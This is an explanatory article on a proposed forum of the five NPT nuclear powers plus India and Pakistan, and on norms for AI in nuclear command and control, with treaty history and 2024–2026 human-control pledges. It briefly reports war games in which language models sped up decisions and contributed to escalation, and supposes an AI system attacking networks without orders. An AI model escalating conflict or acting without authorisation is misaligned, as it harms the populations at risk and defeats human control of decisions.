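# A P5 plus two forum: the five recognised nuclear powers, India and Pakistan on AI in nuclear command and control

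## What a P5 plus two forum would be

P5 plus two, also written P5+2, is a proposed forum for seven nuclear-armed states to discuss nuclear risks. Its members would be China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States, India and Pakistan. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises only the first five as nuclear-weapon States. Those five have consulted each other on nuclear matters since 2009, in what is called the P5 process. India and Pakistan never joined the treaty and are not part of those consultations.

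The forum does not exist. The idea comes from Track 2 talks, which are unofficial meetings of experts and former officials whose results bind no government. There is no known public record of an official meeting of the seven under this name, on artificial intelligence (AI) or anything else. UNIDIR (2023), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, noted that no platform like the P5 process existed with or among the four nuclear-armed states outside the NPT (India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan). The one partial precedent is that officials of the five met India, and perhaps Pakistan, between 2011 and 2013 to discuss fissile material.

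The question is whether such a forum could set norms on the use of AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). NC3 is the people, sensors, links and procedures through which a state detects an attack, decides on nuclear use and transmits orders. A norm is a shared expectation about how states should behave, built up through their statements and practice. States that break a norm may lose trust, but they do not break the law. A treaty is a written agreement that binds its parties in international law, often with rules on inspection and withdrawal. Nuclear testing is the subject of both a norm and a treaty. *The Potential of the P5 Process* (Countryman, 2025) describes a de facto moratorium on tests that the five support, alongside a test-ban treaty that has never entered into force.

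The seven states' nuclear arsenals differ greatly in size. In its 2025 yearbook, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated that in January of that year Russia had 4,309 warheads in its military stockpile, the United States 3,700, China 600, France 290, the United Kingdom 225, India 180 and Pakistan 170. These counts exclude retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. Russia and the United States hold about 85 per cent of the seven's total, while India and Pakistan together hold under 4 per cent. SIPRI also estimated that China's stockpile was growing by about 100 warheads a year, so the figure for China will go out of date fastest.

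### Where the name comes from

The earliest use of "P5+2" in this sense found so far is from September 2021, though older ones may well exist. In the SIPRI paper *Reinvigorating South Asian Nuclear Transparency and Confidence-Building Measures*, Saalman and Topychkanov (2021) reported Track 2 interest in closer "P5+2" engagement on strategic stability. They listed consultations on AI and nuclear risk as a separate proposal and did not tie it to the seven states. A forum where these seven discuss AI therefore goes a step beyond what the paper reported.

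The format predates its name and grew out of a long dispute over a fissile material cut-off treaty, which would ban the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. Many governments have wanted such a treaty since the 1990s. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva was supposed to negotiate it, but the conference works by consensus, and one member or another has always blocked talks from starting. By 2009 that member was Pakistan. In March 2009 the former US official Christopher Ford argued for a treaty among nuclear-armed states alone in *Five Plus Three*, published by the Arms Control Association.

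Governments then tried something similar. After a meeting in Paris in 2011, the five issued a statement, published by the UK government, promising to renew their efforts on the fissile material cut-off treaty with "other relevant partners". They met again in Geneva in August and in New York in October, where India joined them. In *Progress on Commencing Fissile Material Cut-Off Treaty Negotiations*, a speech she gave as US assistant secretary of state, Gottemoeller (2011) called this the "P5 Plus consultative process". She added that the five were discussing the matter with Pakistan and Israel individually, so the meeting that an official has confirmed included six states.

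It is unclear whether Pakistan ever joined the talks as a seventh participant. Andrea Berger, an analyst at the Royal United Services Institute in London, wrote in autumn 2012 in the Arms Control Association's *Finding the Right Home for FMCT Talks* that the talks included India and might soon attract Pakistan. A few months later, Berger (2013), in *The P-5 Plus Talks and Prospects for Progress*, described a forum of seven that included Pakistan, but later in the same commentary called the participants beyond the five "rumoured". In the part of a UN speech reproduced in Inside Defense's *FMCT follies*, Gottemoeller, a US official, referred only to "the P5 and others". Collina's *Disarmament Consensus Eludes UN*, from autumn 2013, also mentioned meetings with other nuclear-armed states without naming them.

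Pakistan's presence is best treated as unconfirmed. The talks did not achieve their purpose, and in March 2025 Countryman still listed the deadlock in Geneva among the subjects the five ought to discuss. The talks set a modest precedent by showing that the five have been willing to meet officially with at least one nuclear-armed state outside the NPT, on a single technical subject and with little publicity.

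Berger's 2012 article for the Arms Control Association also gives the clearest reasons for stopping at seven. The five and India kept insisting that any talks must include the "key states" but rarely defined the phrase, so Berger inferred from their conduct which states they meant. North Korea was excluded because officials of the five thought inviting it would go too far towards legitimising its weapons. Israel was excluded because it does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, which made its consent to a verifiable treaty implausible, and because the other nuclear-armed states did not regard it as a significant factor in their own nuclear planning. These reasons concerned talks on fissile material, but much of the reasoning also applies to talks on AI in nuclear command and control. Inviting North Korea would raise the same objection about legitimacy, and a government that will not confirm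 that it has nuclear weapons can hardly explain how it commands them.

### Other groups called P5

The name "P5" can be confusing because it is short for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, who are also the five nuclear-weapon States of the NPT, and the two roles carry different powers. Each permanent member can veto a Council resolution, and the Council can make decisions that bind every UN member. In the P5 process, the same governments send officials to explain their nuclear doctrines to one another and occasionally agree on a joint statement. They work by consensus and cannot bind other states. Countryman, a former US assistant secretary of state who worked on these questions, prefers the term "N5" for this reason, though he uses the official name in his article.

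Joining a P5 plus two forum would not give India the permanent Security Council seat it has long sought, nor would it make India or Pakistan a nuclear-weapon State under the NPT. It is harder to say how other governments might interpret an invitation.

Another group, the P5+1, added Germany, which has no nuclear weapons, to the five permanent members. It negotiated with Iran over that country's nuclear programme and concluded the 2015 agreement. In a P5 plus two forum, all seven members would have nuclear weapons and would discuss their own forces rather than another country's programme.

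### From sensor to launch

The seven states do not all mean the same thing by NC3. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) point out that the US definition covers the infrastructure for situational awareness, planning, decision making, force direction and force management, while in China the term refers mainly to the software and applications of technical command systems. Both kinds of system exist to warn leaders of an attack and to let them carry out their nuclear plans. This work can be roughly divided into five steps, each of which could involve AI: sensing, assessment, decision, order and execution.

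**Sensing.** Satellites and radars watch for launches, and other intelligence systems follow an adversary's forces. AI can sift this data much faster than people can, and pick out a missile plume or an unusual movement of launchers. It can err by reporting an attack that is not happening (a false positive) or by missing one that is (a false negative). The standard example of a false positive predates modern AI. In 1983 the Soviet Union's partly automated early-warning system, Oko, reported incoming American missiles that did not exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false. But Su and colleagues observe that a state worried about missing a fast or stealthy strike has a reason to automate more.

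**Assessment.** Officers then have to work out whether the signal is real, who is behind it, what it threatens and how much time remains. Software that combines many sources could give them a fuller picture earlier and more time to think. This is the best argument for AI anywhere in the sequence. But machine-learning systems learn from examples, and there have been very few nuclear crises. An adversary might also corrupt the training data. Officers would find it hard to check the result, because it is often difficult to reconstruct how such a model reached its conclusion. The Chinese scholar Lu Chuanying, whom Su and colleagues cite, expects this opacity to make people doubt the system in an emergency, when they would have little time to resolve their doubts.

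**Decision.** The head of government, or another body the state has authorised, decides whether and how to respond. AI could draw up options, rank them, or forecast the adversary's next move. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are candidates for this work partly because real data are so scarce. Su and colleagues cite multiple studies and war games in which such models sped up decisions and contributed to escalation or even nuclear use. These results are a reason for caution, but they are indirect. They show how a model behaves under the rules of a game, and are much weaker evidence of how a president with other advisers would use its advice. The models in those games also date from before October 2025, and newer ones may behave better or worse.

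**Order.** The decision has to reach the forces as a message they can authenticate, over links meant to survive an attack. AI could route messages around damaged or jammed channels and flag signs of intrusion. A fault here could delay a genuine order or, at worst, let a false one through. Su and colleagues count communications as part of decision support. This step gets less attention than the earlier ones.

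**Execution.** Crews release the weapons, and guidance systems steer them. The relevant use of AI is what specialists call adaptive targeting, which includes precision guidance and could extend to changing the aim point as new information arrives. In that case, a leader might approve a strike before any person or system had fixed the exact aim point.

An error early in the sequence carries through to later steps. If the sensors report a launch that never happened and the assessment software confirms the report, the leader decides on a false premise, even if formally free to choose.

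### Deciding, advising and threatening from outside

For the purpose of a norm, "AI in nuclear weapons" covers at least three different things, though diplomats and experts tend to speak of it as one. States could agree further on some of them than on others.

The simplest case is AI that would order a nuclear launch without a human decision. Su and colleagues find broad agreement among states that humans must retain control of nuclear decisions, and multilateral discussion has so far centred on commitments to such control. A government that never intended to build such software gives up little by promising not to, which helps to explain the agreement. States have not agreed on which steps towards a launch a person must perform.

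Advisory AI includes nearly all the sensing and assessment uses described above, as well as AI that prepares options for a leader at the moment of decision. A person still makes the decision, so a pledge of human control alone would not restrict it. Governments also have reason to want it, because better warning and faster analysis could prevent a mistaken launch, though they could also cause one. A norm for advisory AI would have to address testing, reliability, or how much of what a leader sees may come from a machine, which makes it much harder to write than a ban.

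AI in conventional forces can also threaten nuclear forces, although it lies outside the state's own NC3. Software that helps an adversary find mobile missile launchers, track submarines or improve a cyberattack on command links could put a nuclear arsenal at risk even if the adversary uses no nuclear weapons. Su and colleagues stress that such tools are also available to technologically limited states, including those without nuclear weapons, and that nuclear-armed states have begun to write the threat from advanced conventional weapons into their doctrines.

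The three are connected. A state that fears losing its arsenal to a conventional strike may adopt a launch-on-warning posture, which means firing after its sensors report an attack but before the incoming weapons land. This leaves only minutes to assess the warning and decide, which makes software that can do part of the work more appealing. A norm that covered only NC3 would regulate that software but not the conventional weapons that had made it attractive.

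## What the five have agreed on AI and nuclear weapons

The five have no joint agreement on AI in nuclear command and control. France, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly promised in 2022 to keep humans in control, and China made a narrower promise with the United States in 2024. Russia has joined neither. The five have met as a group since 2009 and have jointly affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought".

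### From London to the glossary

The UK defence secretary proposed the P5 process in February 2008 at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, and officials of the five met in London on 3 and 4 September 2009. They compared definitions of nuclear terms, told each other about their doctrines and capabilities, and discussed how they might cooperate after a nuclear accident. They also called on states outside the NPT to work towards disarmament. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints the joint statement from London and those from the next three conferences.

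A nuclear doctrine is a state's account of what its weapons are for and when it might use them. Governments explain their doctrines so that rivals do not mistake an exercise for preparations to attack, or assume that the threshold for nuclear use is lower than it is. AI would fit into these exchanges easily enough. For example, a state that used software to assess warning data could tell the other four what the software did and who checked its results. Nothing the five have published indicates that any of them has done this.

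The early conferences also included practical briefings. In Washington in June 2012, the Americans briefed the other delegations on work at the Nevada National Security Site, where the United States used to test nuclear weapons. They also showed the delegations the State Department's Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which handles the notifications that arms control agreements require. In Geneva in April 2013, Russian and American officials described how they were carrying out New START, the treaty that then limited their deployed strategic weapons.

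The most tangible product of those years was a glossary. The five set up a working group on nuclear terms in Paris in 2011, led by China. The first edition came out in 2015, in time for that year's Review Conference, where NPT members assess the treaty, normally every five years. The five took about four years to define terms they had been using for decades, and a shared vocabulary for AI could easily take as long. They would need one because the American and Chinese governments mean different things by NC3.

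### The January 2022 statement

In December 2021 the five met in Paris, with France as chair, ahead of a Review Conference due to open the next month. On 3 January 2022 their leaders issued a joint statement affirming that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Ozimek (2026) recounts in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* that Ronald Reagan used these words in his 1984 State of the Union address and that they went into a joint US-Soviet statement in Geneva in November 1985. The 2022 statement was the first time France, the United Kingdom and China had joined the United States and Russia in endorsing them.

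In less famous parts of the text, the leaders described reducing strategic risks as one of their foremost responsibilities. According to the Bulgarian text in 24 Chasa's *Съвместна декларация на петте ядрени сили за предотвратяване на ядрена война*, they also said that nuclear weapons, as long as they exist, should serve to defend, deter aggression and prevent war, and offered to work with all states to improve the conditions for disarmament.

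The statement does not mention AI. In its most relevant passage, each of the five says it intends to maintain and strengthen its national measures against the unauthorised or unintended use of nuclear weapons. A launch ordered because software had confirmed a false alarm would surely count as unintended, so a government could cite this passage as a reason to test its warning software more thoroughly. But because the measures are national, each state chooses its own and need not tell the others what they are.

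Seven weeks later Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and within days President Vladimir Putin announced a heightened alert for his nuclear forces. He never disowned the sentence about nuclear war, and he endorsed it again in 2026. It has probably lasted because it commits the governments that repeat it to so little. A joint pledge of human control would commit them to slightly more, since it would rule out at least machines that could launch nuclear weapons on their own.

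### The meetings since the invasion

The invasion ended the main US-Russian channel on nuclear weapons, the strategic stability dialogue. Washington broke it off after three meetings under President Joe Biden, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The United States and China met on nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China declined to continue, citing US arms transfers to Taiwan.

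The P5 process continued at a lower level after both had ended. Officials of the five met under Russian chairmanship in Riyadh on 29 February 2024 and in Geneva on 23 July 2024. China then took over as chair and convened an expert-level meeting in Dubai on 4 December 2024. According to the Chinese press release, the participants discussed nuclear doctrines candidly and agreed that such talks help avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation.

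The United Kingdom took over the chair in September 2025. In its national report to the 2026 Review Conference, the British government wrote that it had convened two meetings, the more recent in December 2025. They covered doctrines, perceptions of strategic risk and practical steps to reduce it. Britain also supported a network of young professionals from the five countries, who were meant to come up with new ideas.

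The current chair of the process is uncertain. Russia's and China's turns each lasted about a year, so Britain's would have ended in the autumn of 2026. The earliest conferences went from London to Paris, so France may be next, but this is a guess.

None of these accounts of the 2024 and 2025 meetings mentions AI. This is weak evidence that nobody raised it, because the accounts are only a few sentences long and a discussion of doctrine or of "perceptions of strategic risk" could well have included it. A clearer change is that these records come from whichever government held the chair, whereas after each of the first four conferences the five published a joint statement several paragraphs long. Officials who can no longer agree on a joint account of an ordinary meeting would struggle to agree on new language about AI.

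The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) have held roundtables on nuclear risk with participants from all five countries. Experts in these Track 2 talks have fewer constraints than officials and can test wording that governments might later take up.

### Who has promised human control

Three of the five, France, the United Kingdom and the United States, have made the broadest promise. In a working paper for the August 2022 Review Conference, they undertook to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign ..." on the use of nuclear weapons. Sensors and assessment software inform a leader's decision, so the word "informing" extends the promise to much of what happens before the decision, as well as the order and launch that follow. But each of the three can judge for itself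 which actions are "critical".

The United States and Britain made similar promises individually in the same year. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. In its defence AI strategy, the British government committed to "human political control" of its nuclear weapons, regardless of any use of AI in its strategic systems. The British phrase concerns who holds authority more than the work done by officers and software at lower levels.

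In May 2024 Paul Dean, a US State Department official, publicly invited the remaining two, China and Russia, to make a similar statement and said that it would be welcome in the P5. American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva the same month, though Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported that the talks were not believed to have addressed nuclear decisions.

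China agreed through its president, Xi Jinping. When he met Biden in Lima in November 2024, the White House announced that the two had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The official Chinese summary included the same point. The leaders also stressed that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

The Lima wording is narrower than that of the 2022 working paper because it covers only the decision, leaving advisory software unrestricted. The 2022 wording would also require human control over that software's assessment of a warning, at least if the state regarded that assessment as critical. So although China and the three Western powers all favour human control, they have endorsed different amounts of it. Only the United States is party to both texts. Neither text provides a way to check compliance.

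Russia's published nuclear doctrine, which Putin revised in November 2024, gives the president the decision to use nuclear weapons. This provision allocates authority within the Russian state. It is not a promise to other governments to keep the decision under human control, and it does not cover software that might advise the president or carry out the order.

In November 2026, Diário de Notícias' *China, EUA e Rússia negoceiam acordo sobre uso de IA* relayed a South China Morning Post report that Russia had been more cautious than China about formal limits on AI in nuclear systems and had not publicly endorsed the US-Chinese understanding. Fakti.bg's *China, Russia and the US Discuss AI Restrictions on Nuclear Arsenals*, published the same month, said Russia was cautious because such limits could reduce its freedom of action. Головне в Україні's *США, Китай і Росія готують переговори про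 ШІ та ядерну зброю*, a Ukrainian account of the same report, also from that month, added that Russia does take part in wider discussions of the technology's risks.

It is easy to check that Russia has not publicly endorsed the pledge. The explanation is less certain, because it comes from press accounts and not from Russian officials. A government might refuse such a pledge because it plans to automate more of its command system. It might equally refuse because it wants something in return or because, while at war in Ukraine, it does not want to sign a text that Western states wrote.

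### The 2026 Review Conference

The NPT Review Conference of 27 April to 22 May 2026 was an opportunity to close the gap. All five attended, along with most other governments, and the UN General Assembly had already addressed AI in nuclear command in resolution 80/23. Drafts of the final document included language on human control, but it had been removed by the fourth revision. The Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) says the conference "failed to address the nexus between AI and nuclear weapons".

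The conference works by consensus, so the passage could have been removed even if most delegations wanted it. Still, a pledge that three of the five had made in 2022, and that China had accepted in part in 2024, could not get through a negotiation that included all five. The five also made no joint pledge of their own at the conference, and six months later Russia had still not publicly accepted one.

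The NPT setting may have made the task harder. Members without nuclear weapons want the five to disarm, a goal the treaty obliges the five to pursue in good faith. Some of these members worry that rules for safer command systems would treat the weapons as permanent. The five do not face this objection when they meet alone, but they have not taken advantage of that.

### The US-Chinese dialogue

By the autumn of 2026, the American and Chinese leaders were regularly discussing AI. When Xi visited the White House in September, he and President Donald Trump agreed to set up a safety channel for AI, as reported in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Xi called for safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

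Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, described the plan in more detail in a speech on 10 November. Reuters covered the speech in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), published in The Straits Times. The two governments would hold a dialogue on "superintelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. They expected toExchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command", and to alert each other directly to serious incidents.

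The dialogue is mainly about civilian AI models and what might go wrong with them, but it could still be useful in a nuclear crisis. If an AI system in one country attacked the other's computer networks without orders, the first government could use a direct channel to explain itself before the second concluded that a war had begun. The published plan does not cover whether nuclear commanders would have access to the channel or believe what came through it.

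Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump spoke at the White House that Friday of "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

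The new understanding is wider than the one at Lima because it covers all major military operations. These would ordinarily include a nuclear strike, though Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons. But the new understanding is weaker on the role of humans. The leaders at Lima wanted humans to control the decision, while Bessent spoke only of humans being involved. An officer who approves a machine's recommendation within seconds is involved in the decision but has little control over it.

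The evidence for the understanding is also weaker. At Lima the White House released a sentence that the Chinese summary echoed. This time the military part comes from a cabinet member's television interview. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure "that AI remains under human control", but that line, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), concerns AI in general. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments have yet to settle which operations count as major.

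### The three-way summit in Shenzhen

For about a week in November 2026, it looked as though Russia might join the United States and China. On 11 November the South China Morning Post, citing unnamed sources, reported that American, Chinese and Russian officials had spent several weeks preparing for a possible meeting of their presidents. Several other outlets relayed the story. According to Diário de Notícias's summary, the talks had come to focus on subjects where consensus seemed possible, above all AI in nuclear command and control. The proposals included a commitment to keep decisions on nuclear use under human control and a joint declaration against nuclear war.

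Two harder subjects, the war in Ukraine and the denuclearisation of the Korean peninsula, had largely dropped off the agenda. The United States still wanted to discuss limits on the three arsenals. China refused because its own is so much smaller, and offered talks on nuclear transparency as a more modest alternative. Heather Williams of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, whom the newspaper had consulted, thought the three might agree to notify one another of missile launches. China had drawn criticism in July for test-firing a missile from a submarine without the usual notice. A ban on cyberattacks against nuclear command systems was also possible, though apparently less likely.

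Officials confirmed only part of this. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said a broad range of issues could be discussed, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman confirmed that the three governments were in contact about a meeting. Peskov also said that Russia was ready to discuss nuclear disarmament but that China opposed putting it on the agenda, according to Kommersant's *SCMP узнала о переговорах Китая, России и США насчет ИИ* (2026). These comments support the report that the three were negotiating over a summit, but the claim that human control was part of the negotiation rests on the South China Morning Post's sources.

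The leaders of these three countries met on 19 November, their first meeting as a group. Their declaration has four points, and the full text in Global Times' *Full text* (2026) contains no reference to AI or human control. The White House and the Russian and Chinese foreign ministries each published the declaration, and Ozimek found that the main difference between the versions was the order in which they listed the leaders and countries. It is therefore unlikely that one government left a passage on AI out of its version.

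Only the declaration's fourth point concerns nuclear weapons. In it, the presidents reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and said their countries would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The other three deal with UN reform, supplies of petroleum products, and the immunity of state officials from international courts. The declaration has no provision on missile notifications or cyberattacks. The Arms Control Association noted that it lacked any steps to limit arsenals or manage nuclear risks.

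Putin acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals and said that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, welcomed the sentence on nuclear war but also wanted action on disarmament.

The omission of AI is surprising. According to Головне в Україні, one of the South China Morning Post's sources had expected a deal on AI to be easy, since it would largely match positions the three had already stated. That was true of two of them, but Russia had never publicly endorsed the pledge, so the deal would have been a new commitment for Moscow.

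No government has explained why the commitment did not appear. The most likely reason is that Russia would not accept it. Trump and Xi reached their own understanding on human involvement at about the same time, in Shenzhen, so the United States and China had no objection, at least in principle. But preparations were slow and the meeting was in doubt until shortly before it happened, so the officials may have kept only what they could finish in time. The newspaper's sources may also have overstated how far the talks on AI had got.

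The dialogue on nuclear risks between China, Russia and the United States could return to the subject. It has no timetable, though the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the three countries would keep coordinating at working level. France and the United Kingdom, the other two members of the P5 process, are not taking part.

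## Why India and Pakistan are outside the existing arrangements

Every member of the NPT joins as either a nuclear-weapon State or a non-nuclear-weapon State, depending on the date of its first nuclear explosion. India and Pakistan tested too late to count as nuclear-weapon States. They could join only if they gave up their weapons, which neither will do, or if the treaty were amended, which all five recognised nuclear powers would have to accept.

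### The 1967 cut-off

Article IX(3) of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published in full by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon State as one that made and exploded "a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device" before 1 January 1967. China, the last of the five to test, had done so in 1964. Governments began signing the treaty in July 1968, so the definition in effect listed the nuclear powers of the day.

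India first tested in 1974, seven years after the cut-off. It called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" (Sethi, 2024, *Southern Asia 26 Years After the Nuclear Tests Review*), but this does not change India's status, because the definition covers any nuclear explosive device, whatever its purpose. For the next 24 years India kept what its officials called a nuclear option, without declaring an arsenal. It tested again on 11 and 13 May 1998. Pakistan followed on 28 and 30 May, 31 years after the cut-off.

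India and Pakistan could still join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, since Article IX leaves it open to all states. But each would have to promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons (Article II) and accept safeguards, which are inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), on all its peaceful nuclear activities (Article III). In practice, each would have to dismantle its arsenal.

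A few countries have taken this route. In *Ministers Meet on Nuclear Crisis*, written for the Carnegie Endowment days after Pakistan's tests, Cirincione (1998) cited South Africa, which had abandoned its nuclear programme, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which had given up the weapons they inherited from the Soviet Union. Russia's later invasion of Ukraine has weakened the case for disarming next to a nuclear-armed neighbour.

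The alternative is to change the definition, but India and Pakistan cannot propose an amendment themselves because Article VIII allows only parties to the treaty to do so. If a party proposed one, the treaty's depositaries, the United Kingdom, Russia and the United States, would circulate the text. They would have to call a conference if a third of the roughly 190 parties, or some 64 governments, asked for one.

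A majority of all the parties, about 96, must then approve the amendment. That majority must include all five nuclear-weapon States and every party that sits on the IAEA's Board of Governors when the proposal is circulated. The amendment takes effect only once a majority of the parties, again including all five and those Board members, have ratified it, and it applies only to the parties that have ratified. India could therefore be a nuclear-weapon State in its dealings with some parties and not with others.

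Each of the five can therefore block an amendment twice, and so can any party on the Board. China would have an obvious reason to do so because it has a disputed border with India. Many members without nuclear weapons would object too, since they gave up the option of building them and the amendment would reward two countries that did not. In June 1998 Madeleine Albright, then US secretary of state, said that "the NPT will not be amended to accommodate either country". Cirincione thought amendments "practically impossible" with the 185 members the treaty had at the time.

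### Why each country refuses

India's main complaint is that the Non-Proliferation Treaty discriminates. The best-known statement of this complaint is *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh 1998), a *Foreign Affairs* essay by Jaswant Singh, then an adviser to India's prime minister. Singh argued that the treaty arbitrarily divided the world into nuclear haves and have-nots, and asked why deterrence should not work for India if it works for Western countries. He wanted either universal disarmament or equal security for all.

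Singh put particular weight on the 1995 decision to extend the treaty indefinitely. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, after which its members had to decide whether to extend it, so until then India could regard the privileges of the five as temporary. In Singh's view, the extension made the five arsenals permanently legitimate while their owners were modernising them.

The charge of discrimination accurately describes the treaty. Two states with identical arsenals have different rights under it if one first tested in 1966 and the other in 1968. Defenders of the treaty argue that a fairer rule might have produced a more dangerous world. Cirincione noted that President John Kennedy had feared twenty or thirty nuclear-armed nations by the end of the 1960s, but by early 1998 there were five, plus India, Pakistan and Israel on the threshold. Even so, India's complaint becomes stronger the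 longer the five keep their weapons despite their duty under Article VI to pursue disarmament.

Security mattered to India at least as much as principle. China defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested its first bomb two years later. Singh wrote that India then looked for international guarantees of its security and found none. The NPT was unlikely to appeal to India because it recognised China as a nuclear power and would have barred India from becoming one. Singh also accused China of violating the treaty by helping Pakistan to build nuclear weapons, which he saw as proof that the treaty no longer worked in India's neighbourhood.

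India has kept to this position. In October 2025, India's Permanent Mission to the UN told the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, that there was "no question" of India joining as a non-nuclear-weapon State (*India's Explanation of Vote*, 2025). In almost the same words Singh had used 27 years earlier, it called India "a responsible nuclear-weapon State" and said this was not "a status for others to grant".

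The mission also argued that a resolution urging India to join "promptly and without conditions" was contrary to international law, because states take on treaty obligations by free consent. This is less persuasive than the argument about discrimination, since a government that is only urged to join can still refuse.

Pakistan's reasons centre on India. The Acronym Institute's *6 June Security Council Resolution, 8 June Indian Response* (1998) contains both countries' replies to the Security Council in June 1998. In its reply, Pakistan said that it had wanted South Asia to be free of nuclear weapons, that India's decision to arm had compelled it to follow, and that the issue for it was "one of security, and not of status". It pointed out that India was the one claiming to be the sixth nuclear-weapon State, and asked whether the Council wanted Pakistan to make the same claim.

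Pakistan came close to doing so in 2004, during negotiations on a Security Council resolution about weapons of mass destruction. It said it stayed out of the NPT because the treaty did not accommodate "the reality that Pakistan is a nuclear weapons state" (Permanent Mission of Pakistan to the UN, *Security Council Resolution on Non-Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*). Pakistan may have meant what it said in 1998 and changed its mind once it saw what status could bring.

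In *Burying the Hatchet*, an article for the Arms Control Association, Feroz Hassan Khan (2016) observes that India measures itself against China, while Pakistan measures itself against India. India would therefore still face China even if Pakistan disarmed. If India disarmed, Pakistan would lose the reason it gave in 1998, but it might keep its weapons because, Khan says, they are also meant to offset India's larger conventional forces. It is therefore hard to imagine either country joining the NPT on its own, especially Pakistan.

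### Resolution 1172

On 4 June 1998, days after Pakistan's second nuclear test, the foreign ministers of the UN Security Council's five permanent members met in Geneva and issued a joint communiqué. Two days later, *Security Council resolution 1172 (1998) on international peace and security*, adopted unanimously, endorsed the communiqué, condemned India's and Pakistan's tests and demanded that there be no more. It also called on both countries to stop developing nuclear weapons and the missiles to carry them, and to stop producing fissile material for weapons.

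In paragraph 13 the Council urged both countries to join the NPT and the treaty banning nuclear tests "without delay and without conditions". In paragraph 11 it recalled that under the NPT "India or Pakistan cannot have the status of a nuclear-weapon State". Paragraph 11 restates Article IX(3) of the NPT and creates no new legal bar. It matters politically because the five recognised nuclear powers voted for it, and a government that wants to keep India and Pakistan out of a meeting of nuclear powers can cite it.

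The debate that day leaves little doubt about why they wanted the paragraph. According to the United Nations' *Resolution 1172 (1998) Unanimously Adopted* (1998), Bill Richardson, the US ambassador, said that the tests would not make either country a nuclear-weapon State and that officially granting them that status would undermine the non-proliferation regime. Sweden and Slovenia, two of the resolution's sponsors, made similar points and worried that other countries might see a test as the way to gain prestige.

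Paragraph 11 does not prohibit the five from talking to India and Pakistan about nuclear weapons. The Council itself urged both countries to take part in the fissile material negotiations in Geneva. A forum of seven would contradict the resolution only if the invitation implied that India and Pakistan now had the same legal status as the five.

India and Pakistan both rejected the resolution. Atal Bihari Vajpayee, India's prime minister, told parliament that the call to stop the nuclear programme was unacceptable and that the Council was wrong to treat non-proliferation as a South Asian matter rather than a global one. Pakistan complained that the Council had excluded it from discussions on the text, and called the resolution an attempt by the five recognised nuclear powers to legitimise their own arsenals.

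The resolution imposed no sanctions and had limited effect. Both countries went on building nuclear weapons. Neither has tested one since, though India had already announced a moratorium before the vote.

### An exemption for India alone

In 1998 the major powers treated India and Pakistan much alike. The United States had sanctions on both, and Deputy Secretary of State Strobe Talbott negotiated with each separately about lifting them. Khan says the talks stalled because neither government knew what the other had conceded. Ten years later, India could import reactors and fuel from most of the world's suppliers, but Pakistan could not.

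The rules that changed are those of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), whose members coordinate their exports of nuclear material and technology. The group formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, India had made the plutonium for that test with Canadian and American technology. Zeb's *Fragmented Global Nuclear Order* traces the group to meetings in London of the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France, Japan, Canada and West Germany. Under NSG rules, members should sell nuclear goods only to states with IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. A country with a weapons programme outside the NPT cannot meet that condition, because it would have to let inspectors into the plants that supply its bombs.

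The United States wanted to exempt India from the NSG's rule on safeguards. It negotiated a civil nuclear agreement with India under President George W. Bush, and the NSG granted the exemption in 2008. India had separated its civilian facilities from its military ones and agreed to place the civilian ones under IAEA safeguards. Khan writes that India also cited its democratic government, its record of not spreading nuclear technology, and the prospect of large orders for foreign suppliers. Pakistan's record was much weaker because a network run by its scientist A. Q. Khan had sold nuclear technology abroad.

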